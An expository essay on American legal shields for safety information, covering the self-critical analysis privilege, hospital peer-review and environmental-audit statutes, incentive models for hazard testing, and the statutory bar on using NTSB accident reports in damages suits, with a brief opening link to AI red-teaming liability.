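# Statutory privileges for safety information in aviation, medicine and environmental auditing

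## The legal tools that keep safety information out of a case

Several American laws limit the use of safety information against the people or firms that produced it. Congress and the state legislatures have passed these laws for aviation, medicine and environmental auditing, and federal agencies have added policies with the same purpose but less legal force.

These protections address the legal risk of looking for danger. A firm that tests its product records what it finds, and if somebody later gets hurt, the record helps to prove that the firm could have foreseen the harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury voted 10 to 2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, resulting in a $6 million judgment, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A New Mexico jury had awarded $375 million against Meta the day before, though Carter (2026), in *Social Media's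 Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubted that the verdicts would survive appeal. Meta had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier to study how its services affected users. A former executive who testified in both trials said the researchers' findings seemed to contradict what the company said about itself publicly, and Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, concluded that such research "can become a liability".

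AI developers run the same risk when they red-team a model, trying to provoke it into dangerous behaviour to find its flaws before release. Injury suits against chatbot makers are increasing, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). The law paper *Operational Agency* (2026) classes the risk scores that a model's safety mechanisms generate as "discoverable technical artifacts". *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the developers best placed to foresee an AI system's harms currently have the least incentive to look for them.

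### What each tool does to one memo

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes gas heaters writes a one-page memo reporting that the shut-off valve stuck in 6 of 200 trials. The memo also gives the engineer's opinion that the spring is too weak and recommends a redesign. The company postpones the redesign. A heater then sets fire to a house, and the family sues.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions. The federal rule covers any relevant matter that is not privileged, and since 2015 discovery must also be proportionate to the needs of the case. The family's lawyers can ask for every document about the valve without knowing that the memo exists, and the company must produce the memo unless a privilege protects it.

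Inadmissibility keeps the memo from going before the judge or jury as evidence, but it does not limit discovery. The lawyers can still read the memo, learn the engineer's name from it, question the engineer under oath and send for the test logs. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is a familiar example. If the company fits a stronger spring after the fire, the family cannot offer the repair as proof of negligence, because allowing that could discourage repairs. *Codifying Common Law* (Blander, 2013) proposed the same treatment for hospitals' internal reviews, so that patients could find out what had happened to them without juries seeing the review.

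A privilege is stronger because it is a right to refuse to hand over a communication or document at all, even a relevant one. The company can withhold the memo, and the engineer can decline to describe it. But most privileges are subject to the underlying facts rule, which means they protect a report or analysis but not the events, original records and witnesses behind it. The family can still ask the engineer whether the valve stuck, and how often, and can demand the raw logs. It loses the diagnosis of the weak spring and the most convenient proof that managers had a written warning. When a document mixes fact and opinion, as this one does, a judge may read it privately to decide what the privilege covers, a procedure called in camera review. Blander reports that New Jersey's highest court ordered one in a 1985 hospital case, directing that "strictly factual" contents go to the plaintiff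 and that opinions get more protection.

Penalty immunity is a regulator's promise to waive or reduce punishment for a reported violation. If the sticking valve breached a safety standard, and the company sent the memo to the agency that enforces it, immunity would spare the company some or all of the fine. The family could still sue over the valve and demand the memo. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) points out that private parties can still bring suits based on violations that companies disclose under the Environmental Protection Agency's leniency policy.

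Confidentiality protection stops an agency from releasing information it has received, for instance to a journalist who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. The agency can still read the information and act on it. Federal employment discrimination law includes this kind of protection, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). Commission staff commit a crime if they make an employer's records public before a proceeding begins, but the Commission may use those records against the employer, and the ban does not cover the person who brought the complaint.

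### Five questions to ask of any shield

Statutes combine these tools in many ways, and a shield's title seldom reveals the combination. Five questions do.

1. What information qualifies? A shield may take in the whole memo or only the engineer's opinions.
2. Who must hold it? Some shields apply only to the papers of a particular committee, or only after the information reaches a neutral custodian, a body without power to punish that receives reports in the regulator's place.
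3. Which use does the shield block: discovery, evidence at trial, punishment or publication?
4. Whom does it bind? Private plaintiffs, regulators, prosecutors and the public are separate audiences, and few shields stop all of them.
5. What defeats it? A plaintiff's exceptional need may do so, or the firm's own earlier disclosure of the document.

A District of Columbia statute, quoted by a federal judge in *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center* (1989), protects the minutes, analyses, findings and reports of four kinds of medical committee. It blocks both their discovery and their admission into evidence in civil and administrative proceedings, except in cases of "extraordinary necessity." It does not mention criminal proceedings or the press. Following the rule that a privilege does not cover underlying facts, the statute does not protect patients' primary health records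 or statements that people submit to the committee.

### The privilege that judges tried to build

Courts had created a forerunner of that statute. Before legislatures took much interest, a firm with a damaging internal review could try two established protections, but neither fitted well. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation, though an opponent who shows substantial need can still obtain most of it. The heater engineer wrote to other engineers in the ordinary course of business, to prevent an accident rather than to defend a lawsuit over one. Some firms bring lawyers into the testing itself. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, a 2024 article from a privacy professionals' association, describes attorneys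 joining hands-on red-teaming. Their presence does not guarantee attorney-client privilege, which lapses when in-house counsel is doing work that calls for management skill instead of legal skill.

The self-critical analysis privilege, which judges created to protect candid internal reviews, began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a malpractice suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over the death of Frank Bredice in December 1966. The plaintiff asked for the minutes and reports of any hospital committee that had dealt with the death, and Judge Corcoran refused. The committees met because the national accreditation body for hospitals required staff to review selected deaths, complications and diagnostic errors at least once a month, and members understood that their discussions would stay confidential. Corcoran reasoned that doctors would not criticise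 one another's work if a suggestion made in a meeting could be used in court as a denunciation of a colleague. He gave the minutes a "qualified privilege", which a plaintiff could overcome by showing exceptional necessity.

Corcoran gave little support for his flat prediction that discovery would end such deliberations, naming one witness, a doctor. After the discovery rules changed, the plaintiff tried again, but a second judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia followed the ruling in October 1970, and the federal appeals court affirmed in 1973. A federal judge in New York who faced the same question in *Gillman v. United States* (1971) quoted Corcoran's "lucid argument" and described the dilemma as one of "both sides being right".

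Other trial judges extended the privilege beyond hospitals, mostly to internal disciplinary inquiries and to the equal-employment reports that government contractors had to file. They occasionally applied it to physical safety, as in 1984, when a New Jersey court protected the evaluative parts of a utility's inquiry into a car accident but released the factual parts. *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a suit in which American Airlines kept consultants' "top to bottom" safety reports from former employees who alleged age discrimination.

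Scholars disagreed about how firm the protection should be, and Blander describes two opposing positions. A 1983 note in the *Harvard Law Review* argued for something close to the attorney-client privilege, on the ground that disclosure chills both the people who write the analysis and the people who supply them with information. The note also criticized the underlying facts rule, since fear of disclosure can suppress facts as easily as opinions. James Flanagan, a law professor writing the same year, saw the protection as a matter of a judge's ordinary discretion over discovery, not a true privilege. He accepted that medical peer review needed confidentiality, but pointed out that an internal report is plainly relevant and gives a plaintiff a "road map" of events.

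The Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a special privilege for confidential peer reviews in a case involving the University of Pennsylvania. The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission of race, sex and national-origin discrimination. The Commission subpoenaed her review file and those of five men who had fared better. The university argued that the Commission should have to show a specific need for the peer reviews, beyond their relevance. The Court noted that Congress had brought universities under the discrimination statute in 1972 without creating such a privilege, and it called the balancing of interests like these "particularly a legislative function". Any proof of discrimination was also likely to be in the peer-review files. The Justices saw no clear way to limit the privilege to universities, since writers,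 publishers, musicians and law firms could all make the same claim.

The university argued under the First Amendment that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The Court thought this harm speculative, since some reviewers might hold back but others might support their judgments with specific examples. The case concerned a federal agency's investigation and did not involve physical safety, so it did not strictly decide whether *Bredice* was still good law, but lower courts have since relied on it to reject the self-critical analysis privilege.

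Two years later a federal appeals court heard a case that directly involved a safety review. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on the deck in December 1988 and badly injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking roller chock, a fitting that keeps mooring lines from chafing against the hull, and asked for a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company handed over heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings and claimed the privilege for the rest. The trial court agreed. It let Dowling ask witnesses for objective evidence about the chock, but not "delve into the minds" of committee members. The jury found for the company.

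In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reversed that result and ordered a new trial. The court listed four conditions that a party claiming the privilege would have to meet, and many courts now use them as the test. The material must come from the party's own critical self-analysis; the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of that kind of information; discovery must be likely to curtail that flow; and the material must have been prepared with the expectation of confidentiality and kept confidential. The court did not decide whether the privilege exists, but held that even if it does, it does not cover voluntary routine reviews conducted before an accident.

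The judges refused the privilege mainly because they expected companies to continue such reviews anyway, to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. The court observed that carmakers had kept testing even after an internal Ford memorandum on costs exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The judges also doubted that anyone gathers information about hazards on a ship in order to keep it secret. It might be unfair to use a self-assessment against a firm that the government had forced to write it, but this review was voluntary. Plaintiffs also need these records. Minutes can show whether managers knew of a hazard, thought it dangerous and sent someone to fix it, and a plaintiff seeking punitive damages for a defective product could hardly prove malice without the maker's own safety reviews.

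The court was more open to protecting inquiries held after an accident, where it thought disclosure was more likely to discourage candour. It did not disagree with a Pennsylvania judge who had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's report. The heater company might therefore be able to withhold parts of an inquiry held after the fire, but it would have to give the family the engineer's memo, which was written early enough to prevent the fire.

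*Dowling* is persuasive that firms will hold safety meetings without a privilege, but much less persuasive about what people will write down at them. The evidence about carmakers shows that testing continues, but not that engineers still write down findings such as "the spring is too weak". Neither court had measured candour with and without protection, so the disagreement between *Bredice* and *Dowling* is between two untested predictions about behaviour.

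### Why legislatures acted

The case-by-case method was a problem for anyone deciding whether to write the memo, because a judge would weigh the family's need against the public interest only years later. The more the memo mattered to the case, the stronger the argument for handing it over. Appeals did little to settle the law, because higher courts defer to trial judges on discovery and in many places will not hear a privilege dispute until the case is over. Dowling, for example, could appeal only after losing a jury trial. Hester, a law professor who has worked on environmental audits and privilege disputes, quotes the Supreme Court's remark in a 1981 case on attorney-client privilege that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

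Another reply to the courts is that plaintiffs lose little if a privilege hides only safety documents that nobody would have written without it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1996 when it recognised a privilege for psychotherapy, partly because patients would not speak without one and the evidence would never exist. Hester concedes that this is extremely difficult to prove for safety reviews. All fifty states had also already enacted some version of the psychotherapy privilege, and safety reviews lacked that support.

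Companies and their lawyers therefore turned to statutes. Knight's *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply with Federal Environmental Mandates*, a law-review note from 1999–2000, described a "compliance conundrum" in which firms needed audits to keep up with environmental law but feared giving opponents a "virtual road map" of their violations. Knight judged the common-law protections too narrow and inconsistent to help, and drafted a federal bill. A legislature can specify in advance which documents are protected and require something in return, such as a report to the state or a prompt repair. In medicine, Congress left a peer-review privilege out of one statute, which some courts read as a rejection, but in 2005 it granted a privilege for patient-safety reporting (The Federal Lawyer, 2013).

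New Jersey's Patient Safety Act of 2004 requires hospitals to report serious adverse events and analyse their causes. In exchange, the self-critical material they produce is immune from discovery and inadmissible in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings. A patient's need for the material can no longer override this protection. Blander expected this to make results more consistent but perhaps less fair, and found that lawyers were already disputing whether a hospital had "substantially complied" with the reporting scheme and whether it had created a given document "exclusively" for that purpose.

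## How a legal shield changes a firm's decision to look for hazards

Judge Corcoran predicted that disclosure would end candid reviews, while the Ninth Circuit predicted that companies would continue them. Either prediction could be right, depending on what a firm stands to gain and lose by looking for hazards.

Suppose the heater company has not yet tested its shut-off valve. Its decision depends on six quantities:

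- *p*, the probability that the valve has a dangerous defect;
- *L*, the damages and fines the company expects to pay if the defect exists and nobody fixes it;
- *k*, the cost of testing;
- *c*, the cost of repair;
- *r*, the share of *L* that remains after a repair, because some heaters will fail before the company reaches them;
- *e*, the extra liability that the written test record creates by proving what the company knew.

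A company that does not test expects to pay *pL*. A company that tests pays *k* for certain and, if it finds a defect, also pays *c*, *rL* and *e*. Testing is therefore the cheaper choice if

*p*[(1 − *r*)*L* − *c* − *e*] > *k*.

A perfect privilege sets *e* to zero. The model assumes that tests never miss a defect and that the company cares only about its expected costs. It also assumes that the record hurts even a company that makes the repair, because people injured earlier can still use the record in court.

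### When a privilege makes testing worthwhile

In an illustrative case, *p* = 0.1, *L* = $50 million, *r* = 0.2, *c* = $10 million, *k* = $1 million and *e* = $25 million. Repairing a defect would reduce liability by $40 million, but the repair and the record together cost $35 million, leaving a gain of $5 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a defect, testing is worth $0.5 million. It costs $1 million, so the company does not test. A perfect privilege removes the cost of the record, which raises the value of testing to $3 million, and the company tests.

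The Ninth Circuit's prediction fits a company with more at stake. If *L* were $100 million, testing would be worth $4.5 million even without a privilege, so a privilege would not change the company's decision to test.

The privilege need not be perfect either. In the original example, the company tests as long as *e* is below $20 million, so a privilege with a better than 20% chance of holding up in court would be enough. The Supreme Court's remark that an uncertain privilege is hardly better than none is too strong for this example. It would be more accurate if *e* were $100 million, because the privilege would then need a better than 80% chance of holding up.

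The Coors Brewing Company conducted a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The company disclosed the violations, and the state used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the agency would never have known of the violations otherwise.

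In the model, larger fines (a larger *L*) lead firms to test as long as *e* stays the same. But a record can also raise the chance of getting caught, and then larger fines may not help. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, by the law professors Arlen and Kraakman (1997), gives an example of a firm that must pay a fine whenever the government catches one of its employees breaking the law. Without monitoring, five employees offend and the government catches each with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three offend, but the probability rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but raises the amount the firm expects to pay, and doubling the fine doubles that increase. The paper mainly concerns deliberate wrongdoing, though Arlen and Kraakman expect their basic conclusions to hold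 for accidents where a firm is liable regardless of fault.

Pfaff and Sanchirico model firms that do not know what harm they are causing. A firm first decides whether to pay for an investigation and then whether to fix what it finds, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of the harm. In their example, the chance of detection is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not. Suppose the harm is $3 million and the fine is $10 million. A firm that has investigated expects to pay $3 million if it leaves the problem alone, which gives it the right incentive to fix it. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay half as much. Fining firms only for harms that were worth fixing would make investigation less risky, but firms would still face lower expected fines if they did not investigate.

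### When a privilege lets a known hazard stand

Now suppose that the company already knows the spring is weak and the heaters are in people's homes. Repair would cost $45 million and save $40 million of liability. The engineer's memo would add another $25 million of liability, but only if the company did nothing, because a jury would see that managers had ignored a warning. Without a privilege, repair therefore saves $65 million, and the company makes the repair. A privilege reduces that saving to $40 million, which is less than the repair would cost, so the company leaves the springs alone.

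That is a bad result only if the repair was worth making. If the $40 million reflects all the harm the repair would prevent, then spending $45 million on it is wasteful, and the company would have overspent because of the memo. But liability is often less than the harm, since some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case. If the repair would have prevented $60 million of harm, the privilege leaves society $15 million worse off.

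Pfaff and Sanchirico give a reason to object to extra punishment for known hazards. Federal environmental law treats a firm more severely if it knew of a harm and failed to fix it, which makes it risky for a firm to learn about its hazards. One of their proposals, "inverse negligence", nearly reverses this by adding a fine for harms that the firm never discovered but would have fixed if it had looked. The regulator would need to know roughly what repairs cost. The proposal also relies on ordinary fines that match the harm, so that an informed firm already has reason to make every worthwhile repair. Where liability is too low, the threat of extra punishment if a memo shows that the firm knew of a hazard may be the only thing that gets it fixed.

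The same privilege can encourage a company to look for hazards and discourage it from fixing some of those it finds. No firm would pay to test if it expected to find only defects that were too expensive to repair. But testing also finds defects that are cheap to repair, and a privilege can make the testing worthwhile. The same privilege makes it safer for the firm to ignore the expensive defects.

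### When plaintiffs lose evidence

So far *L* has stayed fixed, which is reasonable for a shield that covers only new test reports, because a company that never tests has no reports to protect. A broader shield might also cover complaint logs, maintenance records and incident reports, which plaintiffs would otherwise use against a company that had never tested. If plaintiffs cannot get the same evidence elsewhere, *L* falls.

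This can undo the benefit of the privilege. With *e* at zero and the other numbers from the first example, the company tests only if *L* is above $25 million. A shield that cut *L* from $50 million to $20 million would reduce the value of testing to $0.6 million, and the company would again choose not to test. The underlying facts rule limits this danger because it lets plaintiffs obtain the original logs.

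Arlen and Kraakman raise a related objection to privileges for environmental audits. If the government cannot use a firm's audits, it catches fewer violations, so it needs larger fines to keep the expected penalty equal to the harm. Those fines may exceed what the firm can pay. A privilege can also protect the employees who broke the law, because prosecutors cannot use the audit against them either. The government could read the audit and promise to use it only against the employees, but Arlen and Kraakman think it "strains credulity" that firms would trust the authorities to ignore what they had learned about the firm itself.

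Firms may also take less care to prevent accidents. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) models firms that choose both how much to spend on prevention and whether to audit themselves. Firms that audit detect accidents sooner, which limits the damage. A privilege and penalty immunity each lead more firms to audit, but those firms also spend less on prevention, so total harm could rise or fall. Arlen and Kraakman accept law professor David Dana's similar point that a privilege shifts money from prevention to auditing. They see this as an advantage because they think firms audit too little to begin with, and they argue that large enough penalties would keep prevention at the right level.

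### Paying for disclosure and repair

A regulator can also reward firms for reporting their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis. If the fine for a violation is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a violator who keeps quiet faces an expected fine of $2 million. If the regulator charges $2 million, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses, violators will confess, and breaking the law will be essentially no more attractive than before. The regulator saves the cost of inspecting the firms that have confessed, and firms that dislike risk gain from paying a known amount instead of risking the full fine. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any system of random inspections without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost.

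Kaplow and Shavell's proof leaves out the cost of processing reports, which they show can cancel the savings. It also assumes that violators know they have broken the law, though Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Such a firm has to investigate before it can report a violation, and Guerrero and Innes note that the discount must then be larger to cover the cost of the audit.

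Even when a firm knows it has broken the law, the discount on its fine can be too small to make reporting worthwhile. Arlen and Kraakman calculated that, under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a large company that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might get only 50% off its fine. Such a company gains from reporting only if the government had at least a 50% chance of catching it anyway.

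A reward for disclosing and repairing a defect affects the heater company differently from a privilege. Suppose the company receives a reward *w* only after it reports the defect and fixes it. Testing now pays if *p*[(1 − *r*)*L* − *c* − *e* + *w*] > *k*. In the first example, the company will test for any reward above $5 million, even with no privilege. In the second, the reward strengthens the case for repairing the springs, whereas the simple privilege weakened it by protecting the company whatever it did next.

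Arlen and Kraakman object that an audit privilege removes a reason not to monitor but gives firms no reason to monitor, though they still judge it better than ordinary strict liability. They prefer a high standard penalty with a large reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Their scheme depends on courts being able to tell whether a firm monitored well enough, and a vague standard could lead firms to do too little or too much.

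Rewards are also limited in injury cases because a regulator's leniency does not stop private suits. If private claims make up most of *L*, the available reward may be too small to matter. Disclosure can also increase *e* by alerting plaintiffs. A legislature might therefore need both a privilege to limit the cost of the record and a penalty reduction to encourage repair.

Pfaff and Sanchirico separate the two incentives because a single fine cannot get both decisions right. Their basic solution is to vary the fine by whether the firm investigated. For the $3 million harm, a firm that looked would pay $10 million if caught, and a firm that did not would pay $20 million. Both would then expect to pay $3 million, so not looking would no longer lower the expected fine. Neither firm would have to disclose or repair anything to qualify for its fine, since the expected fine for leaving the harm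 in place already gives an informed firm reason to fix it.

Regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using indirect evidence, such as how the regulator found the violation. In their example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with revealing documents, compared with 20% of the others. The regulator could therefore impose a lower fine when it finds such documents. For a $3 million harm, fines of $4 million with documents and $24 million without would give both types of firm an expected fine of $3 million, after accounting for the chance of escaping detection. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require four-thirds.) An incriminating memo would thus reduce the penalty, the reverse of its usual effect in litigation.

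Disclosure could also signal that a firm has investigated, since otherwise it would have nothing verifiable to disclose. But a firm might confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico also doubt that self-reporting saves as much on enforcement as Kaplow and Shavell's model implies, because the regulator must stay ready to inspect and some firms will still choose not to investigate. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) similarly concludes that inspection costs fall but do not disappear.

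### What the data should look like

Each effect should leave different traces.

| Change in incentives | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The test record costs the firm less | More tests and audits, more hazards found and repaired, and eventually fewer injuries |
| Ignoring a documented hazard costs less | More known hazards left unrepaired, and longer delays between discovery and repair |
| Plaintiffs lose evidence they cannot replace | Smaller or fewer payments, even by firms that never tested, and less spending on prevention |
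| Disclosure and repair earn a reward | More self-reports and faster repairs, but not necessarily fewer violations |

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, models a facility that decides whether to comply with the law, whether to audit itself and whether to disclose what it finds. A smaller fine for disclosed violations leads some facilities that were already breaking the law to audit and clean up. It cannot increase initial compliance unless inspections or other fines also change, because its only direct effect is to make violations cheaper. Some facilities that used to comply may find it cheaper to break the law, audit themselves and disclose the violations. Reports and clean-ups could therefore both increase while compliance fell, which makes the number of self-reports a poor measure of safety.

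Inspection counts are also hard to interpret. In Guerrero and Innes's model, a privilege may lead regulators to inspect more often, to make up for firms' weaker incentives to take care, or less often, because it denies them the audit records that make an inspection productive. Guerrero and Innes guessed that privileges would reduce both pollution and inspections on balance, and tested this on state-level industry data from 1989 to 2003.

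## Keeping accident investigators' findings out of damages trials

The models above concern records that a firm makes about its own hazards. After a plane crash, much of the evidence comes from a government investigation, and a federal law dating from 1934 limits the use of that evidence in court. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines probable causes and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). It does not write or enforce safety rules.

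The Board publishes its accident reports, but section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars litigants from putting any part of a report into evidence, or relying on it in any other way, when someone sues for damages over a "matter mentioned in the report". The bar applies to defendants as well as plaintiffs and, unlike the District of Columbia's hospital statute, has no exception for a plaintiff's need.

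### The bargain of 1934

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce the job of investigating crashes. According to *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018), an article by a Justice Department trial lawyer, the department published a few full reports that named the airline and the cause, then stopped when the industry objected. For several years it released only statistics and refused requests for reports, even from members of Congress.

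Officials defended the secrecy partly because the department could not subpoena witnesses, and they thought pilots would stop talking if their statements became public. They also feared that published findings would be used in damages suits, which could put young airlines and manufacturers out of business. Elmer Kintz, a lawyer for the department, told a 1930 conference that if it answered every lawyer's request it could "do nothing but appear in civil actions from now until doomsday". Others at the conference replied that coroners disclosed facts about air deaths without difficulty.

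In 1931 Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach, died in the crash of a Fokker F-10A airliner, and the public demanded an explanation. Investigators issued conflicting statements, then retracted them after discovering a mechanical defect present in every F-10A. The Commerce Department took the planes out of passenger service without telling the public why. In 1934 Congress required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal crash and gave investigators subpoena power. As a compromise, it barred the use of the reports in court.

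Investigators' power to subpoena pilots weakened the argument that they needed secrecy to get pilots to talk, although a subpoena cannot make a witness candid. Congress left little record of the bar's purpose, so judges had plenty of room to interpret it. Atwood (1987), in *Admissibility of National Transportation Safety Board Reports in Civil Air Crash Litigation*, quotes a government aviation lawyer who wrote in 1950 that the bar's scope and purpose were "the subject of great uncertainty".

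### What a plaintiff can use as the investigation proceeds

On September 5, 1996, cargo caught fire aboard Federal Express Flight 1406. The crew landed, but the fire destroyed the plane. Investigators soon focused on a DNA synthesizer owned by Chiron Corporation and made by PerSeptive Biosystems. The resulting dispute led to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999), which describes how an investigation works.

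The NTSB begins by choosing outside organisations, called parties, to help its staff. Chiron and PerSeptive both joined as parties. A party must be connected to the accident through its employees, activities or products, and must supply technical experts. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, has a right to take part. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a party may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and the NTSB can remove a party that withholds information.

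Victims take no part in the investigation. The NTSB controls the wreckage, and manufacturers often dismantle and test their own components for it. A plaintiff can sue, interview witnesses and use discovery to demand the companies' ordinary records, but an NTSB regulation restricts the release of investigative material. Rosa describes a 2016 case in which a federal judge in Oklahoma let the manufacturer Beechcraft withhold its communications with the NTSB because the final report had not yet come out. After the cargo ship *El Faro* sank in 2015 with 33 crew members aboard, the NTSB similarly said that the ship's operator could not give the families' lawyers what it had given investigators. The judge asked how executive officials could tell a court how to handle its cases. The NTSB then allowed disclosure under a protective order, and the families settled their wrongful-death suits before the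 final report appeared.

Plaintiffs are in a better position once the NTSB opens its public docket of factual reports. The agency's *The Party System* explains that each group of investigators writes a factual report and asks its parties to verify it before the reports go into the docket. Plaintiffs can offer these reports at trial, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. The main obstacle is the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true. In a 2006 case that Rosa discusses, a South Dakota federal judge admitted the NTSB laboratory's analysis of a crashed Cessna's wreckage. But the judge excluded the engine maker Teledyne's conclusion that its engines had worked properly, calling it a "self-serving statement by a party".

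Next, the parties submit proposed findings, and the Board deliberates in a public meeting and adopts its final report. A plaintiff can then study the Board's reasoning and hire experts to investigate the same cause. The Daily Journal's *The Role of the NTSB in Aircraft Accident Litigation* points out that a plaintiff who disagrees with the Board can also try to prove a different cause. Neither side can tell the jury what the Board decided.

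Chiron and PerSeptive thought something else aboard Flight 1406 might have started the fire, and asked the NTSB for the cargo list. The agency refused, partly because Federal Express considered the list a trade secret. Federal Express had meanwhile sued both companies, which feared that a report written without the list would hurt their defence. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their petition. The Board's report could not be used as evidence against them, parties had no right to the investigation's information, and the companies could seek the data they needed through discovery in the Federal Express suit.

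### How courts separated facts from conclusions

According to Atwood, the first important rulings came in 1951. The D.C. Circuit held that a trial judge could compel an investigator to testify, since investigators were often the only people who had examined the wreckage, but it excluded the agency's report. Eight months later the Second Circuit admitted an investigator's written account of a wreck because it contained observations but no opinions about the cause.

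Two later appeals courts went further and excluded only the agency's views on probable cause, in *Berguido v. Eastern Air Lines* (1963) and *American Airlines v. United States* (1969). The *Berguido* court described this as a compromise between absolute privilege and giving litigants all the information about an accident. The result resembles the underlying facts rule, even though the statute's wording is "no part".

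In 1975 the Board wrote a similar distinction into its regulations. The current version is in *Definitions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR). A "Board accident report" contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and no part of it is admissible. A "factual accident report" contains the results of an investigator's work, and the Board does not object to its use in court. The regulation distinguishes between whole documents rather than separating facts from conclusions, as *Berguido* had done.

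The difference mattered after United Airlines Flight 232 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, killing 112 of the 296 people aboard. The plaintiffs wanted to use the Board's 123-page report, which gave the probable cause in one paragraph. Judge Conlon of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois excluded the whole report in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991). The Supreme Court had held in 1988 that the hearsay exception for public records can cover investigators' opinions as well as their observations. Conlon reasoned that if the bar covered only the probable cause, nearly everything else the Board thought about the crash could reach the jury.

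The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Chiron* that "the statute means what it says". It explained that courts in the older cases had mislabelled the material they admitted, which really came from investigators' reports. The 1975 regulation now plainly allowed the use of such material, so plaintiffs could get the facts from investigators' reports and judges no longer had a reason to extract them from the Board's own reports.

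### When one document contains both

That solution works best when the facts and the conclusions are in separate documents. According to Rosa, the NTSB began publishing many aviation reports online as a single "final report" in about 2017. In *LeBlanc v. Panther Helicopters* (2018), Rolls-Royce attached one to a motion seeking another company's phone records. The probable cause was on page two, followed by ten pages that would previously have been a separate factual report. The Louisiana federal court struck the whole document and every quotation from it, even though no jury would see the motion.

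In *Olympic Air, Inc. et al v. Helicopter Technology Company et al*, decided in 2022 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the maker of a helicopter blade that failed in flight tried to rely only on the factual statements in an NTSB report. One was that inspections done as required would have caught the cracks in time. Judge Lasnik considered that an educated opinion, but he struck all the statements, "fact or not", because they came from the Board's report. The law firm Schnader Harrison Segal & Lewis, in *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, objected that reports that combine facts with conclusions make factual information "essentially unavailable" to litigants. That overstates the problem in this case, since the judge noted that the NTSB's website linked to a separate factual report.

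*The Admissibility of Factual Portions of NTSB Reports in Air Crash Litigation* (Armstrong, 2024) examines in detail a 2020 case in which an Alaska federal judge took the opposite approach. The judge excluded the analysis and probable cause from a combined report on a floatplane crash but ruled its "Factual Information" section admissible, partly because the information might not exist elsewhere. Both sides had accepted that some of the facts were admissible. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the words "no part", but it addresses a real gap in the evidence for accidents whose dockets contain little information.

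Plaintiffs cannot avoid the bar by having an expert repeat the NTSB's findings or by removing the agency's name from them. Rosa describes *Credle v. Smith & Smith* (2013), which arose from the sinking of a fishing boat off New Jersey that killed six people. Experts can sometimes rely on inadmissible material, but the judge prohibited the families' expert from giving the jury any fact or conclusion based on the NTSB's report. The case settled soon afterwards. In *Knous v. United States* (2013), the plaintiffs' complaint cited the NTSB's finding that an air traffic controller had contributed to a crash. They offered to remove the agency's name, but the judge replied that "passive voice may obscure who made the determination" without changing its source. After a trial, the court differed from the NTSB and found that the controller had acted reasonably.

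In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida extended the bar to reports on other accidents. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit a parked car in Florida in 2019, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs wanted to use the Board's report on an earlier Tesla crash, arguing that the statute covers only lawsuits over the accident in the report. Judge Bloom rejected this argument, reasoning that the "matter" mentioned in a report could be an alleged design defect as well as a particular crash. The order also excluded the Board's safety recommendations and the facts in its report, but allowed investigators' factual reports.

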